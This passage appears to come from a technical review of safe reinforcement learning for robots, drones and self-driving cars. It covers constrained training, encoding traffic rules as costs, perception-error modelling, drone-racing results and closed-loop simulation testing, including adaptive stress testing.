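A policy can keep to a damage budget of five only if its input reflects how much damage it has already done, so *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining budget to the state.

The strict limit doesn't reduce the reward in that example, but it can in others. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a problem with two possible first actions and an average cost limit of 0.5. The best policy takes each action half the time, and its expected cost and expected reward are both 0.5. A strict safety filter, which blocks unsafe actions at run time, forbids one of the two actions because it leads to a total cost above 0.5. If, for instance, the risky action has a cost of 1 and a reward of 1, and the other has a cost and reward of 0, the best policy would have these expected values, but the strict filter would reduce the reward to 0.

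For this reason, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues design filters that work with expected cost. That is sensible if the cost is money or energy, because savings in one run can offset losses in another. But if a cost of 1 stands for hitting a pedestrian, the policy that scores best chooses at random whether to hit someone. The formula is the same in both cases, so engineers have to decide before training which kind of cost they have.

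### Hard constraints in training

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) base their method on this distinction. They accept a positive limit for wear or battery use, but argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, so they set its limit at zero. Because costs are never negative, the average can be zero only if the cost is zero in essentially every run, so a zero limit on the average is equivalent to a zero limit on every run.

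Existing algorithms handle a zero limit badly. In the Lagrangian method, J_c − 0 can't be negative, so the penalty weight can only rise. If the weight starts low, training may produce an unsafe policy, and if it gets too high, the policy may avoid all risk by doing nothing useful. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), another common method, leaves reward out of the update whenever the policy is over the limit and can't get back within it in one step. The update then reduces cost as much as possible, which may steer the policy away from routes that would have been both safe and rewarding.

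At each update, SB-TRPO estimates the largest cost reduction possible within a small change to the policy, but requires only a fixed share of that reduction, 75 per cent in the main tests. Among the small changes that meet this requirement, it picks the one with the highest reward. For example, if the current cost is 8 and the best small change would bring it down to 4, the update has to bring it to 5 or lower. Wagner and colleagues prove that, if the numbers of states and actions are finite, an idealised version reaches the lowest possible cost and the highest reward available at that cost. For the approximate version they run, they prove only that sufficiently small updates are improvements.

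They compared it with ten other methods on seven simulated robot tasks, all with a limit of zero. In the task below, a car has to reach a series of goals without touching hazards. "Safe reward" counts the reward of any run with a violation as zero.

| Method | Runs without a violation | Safe reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 66% | 1.4 | 18 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 75% | 0.23 | 16 |
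| CPO | 82% | −0.73 | 13 |
| C-TRPO (a variant of CPO) | 89% | −1.9 | 8.5 |
| FOCOPS | 27% | 1.6 | 86 |

SB-TRPO offers the best compromise between reward and safety here, since the safer methods earned little or negative reward. But across the seven tasks, its share of runs without a violation ranged from 66 to 100 per cent, so on the worst task it broke the zero limit in about a third of runs. Writing a hard constraint into the training problem therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will keep it, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards at run time.

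The usual limit in this set of tasks is an average cost of 25, and Tomilin and colleagues also call a policy safe if its average is below that. SB-TRPO's policy, at 18, would count as safe by that standard. Wagner and colleagues also gave the other methods a limit of 15 instead of zero. On the easier tasks, the policies became much less safe and gained little reward.

### From a rule to a cost signal

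Training needs a number at every step, but engineering limits and laws are written in words. Simple limits are easy to convert to numbers. In CRAX, a robot receives a cost of 1 for each step it spends above a speed limit, outside a permitted area or with the wrong limb on the ground. For height, the cost grows with the distance above the threshold.

Whether the cost of a violation is fixed or grows with its size affects what the policy learns. Suppose the speed limit is 10 m/s and the cost is 1 for each second above it. One second at 20 m/s has a total cost of 1, while three seconds at 11 m/s have a total cost of 3, so the policy learns that a short burst of very fast driving has the lower cost. If the cost per second is instead the excess speed in m/s, the total for the burst rises to 10 and the total for the slower violation stays at 3.

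Legal rules have conditions and exceptions. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, write three German motorway rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time. One rule requires the car to keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, except for a set time after that vehicle has cut in. A program computes the rule's robustness, a number that is positive when the car keeps the rule and negative when it breaks it, and they use this number as the reward. If the safe gap were 30 m, a gap of 35 m could score +5 and a gap of 25 m −5.

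Translating a law into a formula can change the rule. German law forbids overtaking past a certain sign. Huang and colleagues encode this as a duty to stay in the rightmost lane, which also forbids driving in the left lane when there is nobody to overtake. They also drop some exceptions from a rule about passing on the right, because their recorded data contained no ramps or broad lane markings. A lawyer therefore still has to judge whether the formula matches the law, even when a policy satisfies the formula perfectly.

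*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) does the same for parts of the UK Highway Code. The Code tells drivers to leave enough room to stop safely. The program represents this as a normal stopping distance multiplied by the largest of several factors for traffic, visibility, road surface and vehicle. If a wet road doubles the distance and fog multiplies it by 1.5, a normal distance of 20 m becomes 40 m, not 60 m, even though the two dangers add to each other. The program turns the rule on pedestrian priority into a check that the car begins to slow down when it has to give way, which is weaker than checking that it stops in time. A car travelling at 10 m/s that began braking at 1 m/s² when it was 10 m from the crossing would pass this check but still reach the crossing at almost 9 m/s.

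For each rule that applies, a proposed action scores +1 if it keeps the rule and −1 if it breaks it. The reward is the average score, plus a small bonus for each rule kept, minus a penalty for differing from the recorded expert driver. Dagda and colleagues tested this approach on about 3,600 images from CARLA. A model trained only by imitation passed 92.9 per cent of the rule checks, even though it broke the pedestrian rule every time that rule applied. After reinforcement learning with their best method, the pass rate was 97.6 per cent, with no recorded violations of the pedestrian rule. On icy roads, compliance with the speed rule rose from 43.6 to 100 per cent. Imitation had failed there because the expert, itself a program, sometimes drove too fast for ice.

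These results show that an explicit rule can correct faults the policy copied from its examples. The results are open-loop, so we cannot tell from them whether the car would keep the rules over a whole drive.

### When rules conflict

Huang and colleagues describe a car that is overtaking a long truck when it comes to a no-overtaking sign. If the car stays in the left lane, it breaks the rule. If it moves right, it may not have a safe gap. When each rule has its own limit of zero and no policy can keep both rules, the constrained problem has no solution. The Lagrangian method would keep raising both penalty weights without meeting both limits.

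Huang and colleagues give the rules a fixed order of priority, with safe distance first, the sign second and the rule about passing on the right last. The car should therefore stay in the left lane until there is a safe gap. They chose this order themselves, according to how directly each rule prevents crashes.

An average of the rule scores contains no such order. In the reward used by Dagda and colleagues, if two rules apply and the car can keep only one, the rule score is the same whichever it breaks. Failing to give way to a pedestrian then lowers the score no more than following another car too closely, so the penalty for differing from the expert determines which choice earns the higher reward.

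A policy can avoid some conflicts if it looks far enough ahead. A planner with a two-second horizon cannot react to a violation 2.1 seconds away. Huang and colleagues therefore train a network to estimate future violations from current traffic conditions, including signs up to 100 m ahead, so that the car can move to the right before it draws level with the truck.

### When a rule needs a fact the system cannot observe

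The Highway Code also gives priority to pedestrians who are waiting to cross a road into which a car is turning. No sensor measures whether someone is waiting to cross or standing there for another reason. Dagda and colleagues use a vision-language model to judge this from a single camera image.

Sometimes earlier observations would settle the matter, for example if a child ran behind a parked van a few seconds ago. A policy can't store an unlimited past, so engineers usually give it a window of recent observations. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, show that a policy can then meet the limit in the shortened model and break it in the real problem. If each step costs between 0 and 1 and the window covers the last l actions, the two expected costs differ by at most

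2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)²

where κ, between 0 and 1, measures how quickly new observations make old ones irrelevant.

The remedy is to lower the training limit by this amount. With γ = 0.9, κ = 0.5 and a window of ten, the difference is at most about 0.2, so a true limit of 5 becomes 4.8 in training. With a window of five, the bound is 6.25, so the training limit would have to be below zero, which no policy can meet. A lower limit also reduces reward, because it rules out some acceptable policies. The bound assumes that old observations become less important at every step. That assumption fails for the child behind the van, because the earlier sighting still matters after several frames of an empty street. Zaccaria and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds.

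A related problem arises when the cost is exact but its causes are hard to detect from the policy's observations. CRAX computes costs inside the simulator. By default, it gives the policy direct readings of the agent's body and nearby objects, but it can provide camera images instead. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that learning safe behaviour from images remains largely unsolved.

### When the cost comes from the perception layer

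On a real road there is no simulator to report violations, so engineers may compute the cost from the perception layer's output. Suppose a car approaches an occupied crossing 1,000 times, and its policy always stops if the detector reports someone. In ten of these runs the detector misses the person throughout, and the car drives over the crossing. The recorded cost is zero in all 1,000 runs, because the crossing was recorded as empty in those ten. The policy appears to meet a hard constraint that it broke ten times, and further training cannot help because the recorded cost is already at its minimum.

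The size of this error depends on why the violations happen. If the policy sometimes ignored pedestrians it had detected, most violations would appear in the record. A careful policy violates the constraint mainly when the detector misses a pedestrian, so its violations are more likely to be missing from the record. Training may increase the error, because if the detector misses more people from certain positions, a policy can reduce its recorded violations by approaching from those positions.

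A weakness of Dagda and colleagues' pedestrian result is that the same vision-language model describes the scene for both the reward and the final test. If the model overlooks a pedestrian, the program doesn't apply the priority rule or record a violation. The finding of no violations therefore depends on the model's descriptions being correct. CARLA stores the true positions of pedestrians, so checking against those records could show how many violations the model missed.

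Learned cost models make similar errors even in simulation. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a cost model for a maze task detected only 20 to 30 per cent of the hazardous states after its first 30,000 steps, and needed about 500,000 to become competent. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) compares a network's classifications with what happened later in each run, and finds that the network classified a non-negligible share of unsafe actions as safe.

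Rules in readable code can have the same fault. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), a language model wrote the cost function from a description of the task. One version flagged 40 per cent of safe examples as unsafe, so the researchers asked for 10 to 30 per cent. The next version counted a hazard as too close at about 0.45 m, a distance that depended partly on this target false-alarm rate. Cost functions written this way still did not correctly classify all 100 known unsafe examples.

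Even if the cost at each step is correct, the algorithm still has to estimate the total cost. Liu and colleagues point out that an error in this estimate shifts the effective limit. If the network's estimate is 2 too low and the limit is 5, training accepts a policy whose true cost is 7. They correct for this by comparing the network's average estimate with the average cost of recent runs. This can remove a constant error, but it cannot detect violations that the perception layer never recorded.

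## Preparing the policy for errors in perception and prediction

Every policy that relies on a detector or predictor will sometimes act on wrong information. Engineers can limit the harm by improving the detector or predictor where its mistakes change the plan, and by training the policy on the kinds of mistakes it will encounter. Both methods require more information about the errors than an accuracy score provides.

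### Independent and persistent errors

In the crossing example, suppose the detector checks for a pedestrian at 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 m, and misses the pedestrian in 10 per cent of checks. The car stops if any check finds the pedestrian, so it fails only when all five miss. If the misses are independent, that happens with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 approaches. But if the misses have a cause that lasts for the whole approach, such as a dark coat against a dark wall, the car fails once in ten approaches, even though the detector's score is still 90 per cent.

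Real detectors probably make both independent and persistent errors, and a few persistent ones can cause more failures than all the others. Suppose something hides the person in every image in 2 per cent of approaches, and the detector otherwise misses the person in 8.2 per cent of images, independently. The overall miss rate is 10 per cent, and the car fails once in 50 approaches. If engineers reduce the independent misses until the detector finds the person in 95 per cent of images, the car still fails once in 50 approaches. To find the problem, a tester has to score whole approaches instead of single images.

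The kind of error also changes which action is best. The earlier example assumed a 20 per cent chance that someone is on the crossing, false reports in 5 per cent of empty frames, and penalties of 1,000 points for hitting someone and 5 for an unnecessary stop. After five frames with no report, the chance that someone is there is about 3 in a million if misses are independent, and about 3 per cent if they persist. The expected penalty for driving on is 0.003 points with independent misses and 31 with persistent ones. A policy trained only on independent misses would learn to drive on, which is the wrong choice when misses persist.

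### Errors that matter to the decision

Prediction errors also differ in whether they affect the plan. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested this in *Not All Errors Matter* on a simulated 8 by 8 grid, where a program has 60 steps to fetch a key, open a door in a wall and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six matter for the task: the positions of the program and the key, whether the program is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe a colour, a bit that flips at every step and two moving objects.

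A world model predicts the next state after each action. A planner uses the model to try all 256 sequences of four actions, carries out the first action of the best one, and plans again from the true new state. Wang and colleagues made 48 models by adding random noise to correct predictions, with different amounts on the relevant and irrelevant numbers. They also trained seven neural networks as models.

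Across all 55 models, the rank correlation between total prediction error and success was only −0.25, where −1 would mean that a model with less error always did better. When they counted only the error in the six relevant numbers, which they call decision-relevant prediction error, the correlation was −0.84. Three of the models show the difference:

| Model | Total error | Relevant error | Reached the goal |
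|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise on the irrelevant numbers | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise mostly on the relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.23 | 37% |

Even relevant errors did no harm when they were small, because the planner rounds positions to whole cells. The success rate stayed at 97 per cent when the noise had a standard deviation of a tenth of a cell, but fell to 69 per cent at a quarter of a cell.

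What is relevant depends on the task. In a second version of the world, the colour determines which of two cells is the goal and which is a deadly hazard. A model with noise on the colour succeeded 97 per cent of the time in the original task but 82 per cent of the time in this one. A predictor that is good enough for motorway driving may therefore be inadequate near a school, even if its error is the same in both places.

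This measure is hard to apply to a real system. Wang and colleagues knew which numbers were relevant because they had built the world. When they tried to estimate relevance from data, their estimate gave about 40 per cent of the weight to irrelevant numbers, and the resulting measure predicted success no better than total error did. Among the 48 noise models, wrongly counting the colour as relevant weakened the correlation from −0.98 to −0.45. The stronger correlation is also partly due to the experiment's design, because the planner uses only the relevant numbers. Among the seven trained networks, neither measure ranked the models reliably, and the network with the lowest relevant error reached the goal in only 4 per cent of runs.

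Another trained network failed because it mispredicted one rare event, picking up the key. Its training data were 12,000 random moves, which seldom included a pickup. Its average error was small on every number it predicted, but at the moment of pickup it predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key", and the door opens only if that value is above 0.5. The door therefore stayed shut in every future the planner examined, and the program never reached the goal. A network that predicts pedestrians' movements could have the same fault. People rarely step out suddenly in recorded traffic, so a network that never predicts them doing so can still have a low average error. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the error on critical events separately. They also gave key pickups and door openings more weight in training, which raised success from 75 to 79 per cent, but the difference is smaller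 than the uncertainty in the results.

### Errors that a new plan can correct

Wang and colleagues' planner was given the true state before every action, so it could recover from many bad predictions. Replanning helps less when the description of the current state stays wrong. *REAP* (Swoboda and Geffner, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm that must pick up a target cylinder from a crowded table after moving other cylinders out of the way. A trained network ranks the possible actions, and a motion-planning program checks whether the arm can carry them out.

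REAP normally receives a correct list of which cells of the table are occupied. For the test, Swoboda and Geffner disturbed the simulation in three ways and let the system make one new plan whenever the observed state differed from the expected one. The ranges below cover two versions of the planner, and those in the first two rows also cover several error rates.

| Disturbance | Finished without a new plan | Succeeded after a new plan |
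|---|---|---|
| System misreads 1–5% of cells | 79–87% | 91–100% |
| 2–10% of grasps fail | 75–90% | 85–100% |
| Placement error of about 2 mm | 82–85% | 55–60% |
| Placement error of about 5 mm | 72–73% | 15–19% |
| Placement error of about 10 mm | 51–52% | 7–8% |

A misread cell or a failed grasp is a transient error, because the next observation is correct or the next attempt works. But a badly placed cylinder stays where it is. The table's cells are 40 mm wide, and the system records only which cell a cylinder is in, so it can't represent an offset of 5 mm. When the system replans, it starts from the same wrong description and often fails in the same way. The planner that could search for alternatives recovered no better than the one that always took the top-ranked action. Swoboda and Geffner attribute these failures to the state description rather than the search.

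The tests did not include a cell that the camera misreads every time, for example because it holds a clear glass. Replanning would probably fail there as well, so the high recovery rate for misread cells applies only to brief errors.

### Training on true states or with added noise

Training a policy on the true state from the simulator takes the least computation, and it is fast because the simulator doesn't have to produce images. PlanRL and the delivery robot HMP-DRL both used this method. However, the policy learns to treat its input as exact. If passing 20 cm from a wall is safe in training, the policy may do the same when its position estimate is wrong by 30 cm.

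Engineers often add random noise to the state during training so that the policy relies on it less. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, measured how much less. The policies in this study learned by imitation to control a simulated robot arm in two tasks, moving a can and fitting a nut onto a peg. Malili added noise to the object's position in the recordings. The human demonstrators had steered the arm towards the object, so the arm's own position also contained information about where the object was. The trained policies combined the two sources, giving the noisy reading the weight

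α = V / (V + s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the noise and V is the variance of the error when the policy judges the object's position from the arm alone. One type of policy, a diffusion policy, behaved on the nut task as if that error were about 6.5 mm. With 12 mm of noise, α is 42/(42 + 144), or 0.23, so a reading that is wrong by 10 mm should shift the policy's aim by only 2.3 mm. Malili measured V at one noise level for each policy type and task, and the formula then predicted ten weights at other noise levels with an average error of 0.025.

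These weights come from an open-loop measurement, and most of the apparent protection disappeared in closed loop. When Malili shifted every reading in a run by 10 mm, the arm's aim moved by more than the formula's share in all 15 policies that qualified for the test. Eight of them followed the wrong reading fully by the study's criterion. In the recordings, a person who could see the object had moved the arm, so the arm's position was independent evidence of where the object was. In closed loop, the policy moves the arm towards the wrong reading, so the arm's new position appears to confirm the error.

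Training with noise also made the diffusion policies worse at their task. With perfect readings, their success rates on the can task were:

| Noise during training | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 6 mm | 88% |
| 12 mm | 65% |
| 24 mm | 22% |

Even with 12 mm of noise in the readings, the diffusion policies trained on noise did no better on average than those trained without it. However, training on noise raised a simpler network's success rate on the nut task by 17 to 30 percentage points.

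Malili used simulated noise and only two training runs per setting, and did not test reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning policy moves the arm itself during training, so the same cause would not lead it to rely on the arm's position. But if the noise is independent at every step, the policy can still learn that errors soon cancel out, which is false for a persistent offset.

### Swift and error models from real flights

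A third approach is to measure the errors of the real perception layer and reproduce them in training. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known example, Swift, a drone that raced against human champions. Earlier drones had come close to expert pilots only with external cameras that tracked their exact position. Swift used only its onboard camera, motion sensors and computer. One network found the corners of the racing gates in the image, and a filter combined them with other measurements to estimate the drone's position, speed and orientation. A small policy network then used this estimate to choose the thrust and the rates of rotation.

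The team prepared the policy in four steps:

1. They trained it in simulation on true states, for 100 million steps. This took 50 minutes on one workstation.
2. They flew it on the real track for three runs, about 50 seconds in all, while external cameras recorded the drone's exact position.
3. They compared Swift's own estimates with the exact positions and fitted a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the differences. The model can generate any number of new error sequences that resemble the measured ones.
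4. They trained the policy for another 20 million steps with these errors added to its input. They also corrected the simulated physics from the same flights.

The generated errors drifted gradually during a flight, as the real ones did. The policy therefore had to learn to fly with an estimate that stayed wrong for a while, which it would not have learned from independent noise.

In simulation, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with a policy trained on true states, a policy trained with randomly varied observations and physics, and a classical controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. All four completed the track under ideal conditions. Once the simulation included the measured perception errors or more realistic aerodynamics, only Swift could complete a lap. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours Swift because the other three had no real data. When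 they gave the others the same error model, all three improved, but still only Swift completed the track reliably. However, the test errors came from the same model used to train Swift, so the real races are stronger evidence.

Each race was three laps of a 75 m track with seven gates. The human pilots had practised on the track for a week. Swift won 15 of 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. Swift lost four races after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate and two because it was slower.

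The policy received no information about the opponent's drone, so a better model of Swift's position errors could not have prevented those four collisions. The policy also flew at full speed when it had a clear lead, whereas a human pilot could slow down to reduce the risk of a crash. Swift's error model applied to one track under one set of conditions, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that the perception system can fail if the light changes.

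### Drone racing after Swift

In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won a tournament in Abu Dhabi whose organisers allowed no external tracking, even for preparation. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes how it beat three human world champions using a single camera and a motion sensor, though neither drone recorded a finishing time in the final. The Delft drone's best time for two laps was 16.56 s, and it reached 100 km/h.

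The Delft team trained the policy on the simulated drone's true state, without perception errors. They did vary the drone's physics, by 40 to 50 per cent for most properties in most versions. Guido de Croon, a member of the team, confirmed in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* that training included no simulated vision. In real flight, a separate program had to estimate the state accurately enough for the policy to use.

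MonoRace shows that a policy can reach champion speed without Swift's error models. But the team's simulator predicted lap times much better than crashes. Every version of the policy finished about 90 per cent of its simulated flights, but the version that won the main time trial finished five of its seven real ones. Bahnam and colleagues say the simulator did not accurately represent the vision errors that caused some of the real crashes. They also list the policy's assumption of a perfect state estimate among their design's weaknesses.

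In the next championship, in January 2026, the human pilot MinChan Kim narrowly beat the AI drone in a best-of-nine final, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي* reports that the score was four all when the AI drone hit a gate and could not recover. A researcher from the losing team told the newspaper that lighting absent from training can affect the camera and that turbulence from another drone nearby can disturb the sensors; Swift had similar weaknesses.

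### Training the layers together or inside a world model

Engineers who train perception and policy together, as in AutoDrive-P3, don't have to describe the perception errors separately, because the policy learns from whatever the perception layer produces. The plan's errors also train the perception layer, so nobody has to list the relevant details in advance. This is useful because Wang and colleagues' attempt to estimate relevance went badly. But the layers learn to handle only errors that occur during training, and reinforcement learning needs images that change with the policy's actions. A simulator has to generate those images, and any difference from real ones is a new source of error.

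Engineers can also train the policy on sequences predicted by a world model, which is learned from past experience. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) combines this with joint training for a racing drone, whose policy converts image data directly to motor commands. During training, the world model also learns to output quantities that the drone cannot measure in flight, such as its true state. In flight, this output serves as the drone's estimate of its position, and engineers can read it. The same policy works on different drones without retraining, even if their cameras point at slightly different angles.

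### How a policy exploits a model's errors

A policy trained inside a world model is rewarded for outcomes the model predicts, whether or not they would really happen. Training favors the actions with the highest predicted reward, and some predictions are high only because they are wrong. Suppose ten plans are all worth 0 points, and the model's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will average about 15 points. With 1,000 such plans, it will average about 32. A longer search is therefore more likely to select a plan whose value the model greatly overestimates over one that really works.

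A world model for driving could contain such an error if, in all its training recordings, drivers who came close to a pedestrian were already braking. The model might learn that cars near pedestrians never hit them. Training a policy inside this model would then favor driving on, which is faster than stopping and, in the model, just as safe. The model could still score well on recorded drives, because no driver in them behaves like the new policy. Wang and colleagues cite an example from MuZero, a program that plays games by planning with a learned model. Its model was accurate for the kind of play it had learned from, but much less accurate for unfamiliar policies.

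One remedy is to reduce the policy's reward wherever the model is uncertain. Engineers can estimate this uncertainty by training several models and measuring how much their outputs differ. The policy then learns to avoid situations that the data do not cover. This fails if the models all make the same mistake, as they may when they are trained on the same recordings.

Engineers can also run the policy in the real world and retrain the model on the results. If the model is too optimistic about an action, the policy will try it and the new data will correct the error, but on a road, getting those data might involve a collision. If the model is too pessimistic, the policy avoids the action, so no new data are collected to correct the error. The network that never learned to predict the key pickup had this problem, because its planner never approached the key. Systems that use a world model to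 rank actions during operation can suffer from the same errors.

### How a new policy changes the errors

Perception errors depend partly on how the policy behaves, so an error model fitted to one policy may not suit the next. Swift's first error model came from flights by a policy that used exact positions. The retrained policy relied on onboard sensors and might have flown differently, so Kaufmann and colleagues measured the errors again and retrained once more. Performance and behaviour hardly changed, so one round was enough for Swift. However, this was on a single track, where a new policy can meet only a limited range of new situations.

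MonoRace's fast policies caused sensor faults. Hard manoeuvres and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, and its readings became so wrong that the position estimate failed. This caused both crashes of the version that won the time trial. The team then programmed the drone to replace these readings with values calculated from a model of the drone's physics. The winning version finished two of four flights before the change and all three afterwards. The result is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

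High thrust also bent the camera cable against other electronics, and the interference corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the images in ten recorded flights. Two of those flights ended in crashes. Tests of the same sensors in slow flight would probably have missed both faults.

A policy can also learn to make perception easier. The rewards for both Swift and MonoRace included a term for pointing the camera at the next gate, since the position estimate is better when the gate is in view.

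Speed has a similar effect at the pedestrian crossing. At 10 m/s, the detector runs five times between 30 m and the last point at which the car can stop. If a new policy approaches at 15 m/s, the stopping distance rises to 22.5 m and the car covers 7.5 m between runs, so the detector runs only twice, at 30 m and 22.5 m. If misses are independent, the car now fails to detect a pedestrian in time once in 100 approaches instead of once in 100,000, even though the detector still detects 90 per cent of pedestrians on each run.

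## Testing the whole system in simulation

A test of the detector alone would not reveal the danger of approaching a crossing at 15 m/s. To find such problems, engineers run all the layers together in a simulator, where a collision hurts nobody. They usually work in five steps:

1. Define the operating conditions, such as the roads, speeds and weather in which the car will drive.
2. Choose scenarios that cover those conditions, and decide which details of each to vary.
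3. Run the complete system in closed loop. Simulated sensor data go into the perception layer, and the policy's actions move the simulated car.
4. Score each run against the constraints, for instance by counting collisions and recording the smallest gap to a pedestrian.
5. Search for failures that the chosen scenarios missed.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, in much this way. Their operating conditions were city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and in sunny or cloudy weather. They chose 14 types of scenario, representing kinds of crash that made up 63.3 per cent of those reported in the local Michigan county in 2021.

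In one type, another vehicle cuts in front of the car. Two numbers define each case: the gap and the difference in speed when the cut-in begins. Liu and colleagues worked out how hard the car would have to brake in each case and compared this with 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic. They left out trivial cases and cases in which a crash was unavoidable, and placed the most tests among the difficult ones. They ran every case three times, and a single collision meant that Autoware failed the whole scenario type. It passed six of the 14. Five of the results were:

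| Scenario | Cases | Ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Person crosses at a marked crossing | 50 | 0% |
| Vehicle cuts in | 36 | 0% |
| Car turns left across traffic | 91 | 3% |
| Oncoming vehicle enters the car's lane | 51 | 71% |
| Person crosses away from a crossing | 33 | 79% |

Autoware hit nobody at marked crossings but hit most of the people who crossed elsewhere, so an average over all pedestrians would have hidden the problem.

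A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, which lets them draw conclusions about cases they did not test. This assumption may be false for a learned system, because a neural network's output can change abruptly between two similar inputs. The researchers also set out to judge the decisions of a car whose hardware and software work as intended, so a pass doesn't show what would happen if low sun blinded the detector.

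### Why replayed recordings mislead

An open-loop test replays a recording, so other road users can't react to the planner. If the planner pulls out just in front of another car, that car carries on as if the lane were empty, whereas a real driver might brake or swerve. The test can also make an overly cautious planner look good. On a real road, a car that always waits for a bigger gap may never merge, but a test that lasts a few seconds ends too soon to reveal this.

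*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores from open-loop and closed-loop tests. The closed-loop score came from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA. This score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian.

Across seven planners, displacement error predicted this driving score poorly. The rank correlation was only −0.36, which could easily be due to chance. The planner with the smallest error had the second-worst score.

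A newer open-loop test, NAVSIM, did much better. It checks whether a planned four-second path causes a collision or leaves the road, and measures how much progress it makes. A collision can reduce the score to zero. Across eight planners, NAVSIM's rank correlation with the driving score was 0.90, and it put 25 of the 28 pairs of planners in the same order as the driving score.

Two of the three wrong pairs involved SafeDrive, which had the best results for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It came third in NAVSIM and fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly. But they also say that the version of Bench2Drive used for these eight planners leaves those penalties out of the driving score, so the cause is uncertain. A planner's score can also vary by about five points from run to run, and the scores in the three wrong pairs differ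 by only six to nine.

NAVSIM is therefore useful for discarding weak planners with little computation, but not for choosing between two good ones. A high driving score doesn't prove that a planner is safe, since the score combines safety with progress. NAVSIM's collision measure had a correlation of only 0.45 with the driving score, partly because all eight planners avoided collisions in about 98 to 99.5 per cent of cases.

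### Adaptive stress testing

If a car crashes once in a million approaches, random simulation needs about a million runs to produce one crash. Adaptive stress testing finds crashes faster by training a second policy, the adversary, to cause them. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid each other. The adversary doesn't control the system under test. It controls disturbances, such as wind, sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles:

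1. Engineers specify the probability p(x | s) of each disturbance x in each state s.
2. At every time step the adversary picks a disturbance, and the simulator works out how the system responds.
3. The adversary receives a reward of log p(x | s), which is close to zero for a likely disturbance and strongly negative for an unlikely one.
4. If the run ends in a crash, the adversary receives a bonus. If not, it receives a penalty that grows with the distance by which the system avoided the crash.
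5. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the adversary, and the search keeps the run with the highest total reward.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that end in a crash, the most probable one has the highest reward. Without the third step, the adversary could make an oncoming car swerve into the lane too late for any driver to avoid it.

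Suppose the adversary finds two ways to cause a crash at a crossing. In the first, the detector misses a pedestrian in five frames in a row. Each miss has a probability of 10 per cent, so the probability of all five is 0.00001, with a logarithm of −11.5. In the second, a pedestrian suddenly runs out, with a probability of 0.001 and a logarithm of −6.9. The search reports the second as the more likely failure.

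This ranking is reliable only if the probabilities are accurate. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different time steps are independent. If the misses instead persist, as with the dark coat, the first failure has a probability of 10 per cent and is 100 times as likely as the second, but an adversary that assumes independence would still rank it as less likely.

The method doesn't need access to the system's internals, so it works on both neural networks and ordinary code. Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as a finished program whose internal state they could not read. They also built a version of the method that runs two systems side by side and searches for disturbances that make only one of them fail.

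Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried adaptive stress testing on a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. The planner follows a hierarchy of rules, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In the simulation, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck while the adversary adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They compared the adversary with random errors and with a diffusion model, a network that generates new examples resembling its training data. They repeatedly retrained the diffusion model on the 30 per cent of its error sequences that brought the truck closest to the other vehicle.

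| Method | Runs | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 9 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | about 284 |

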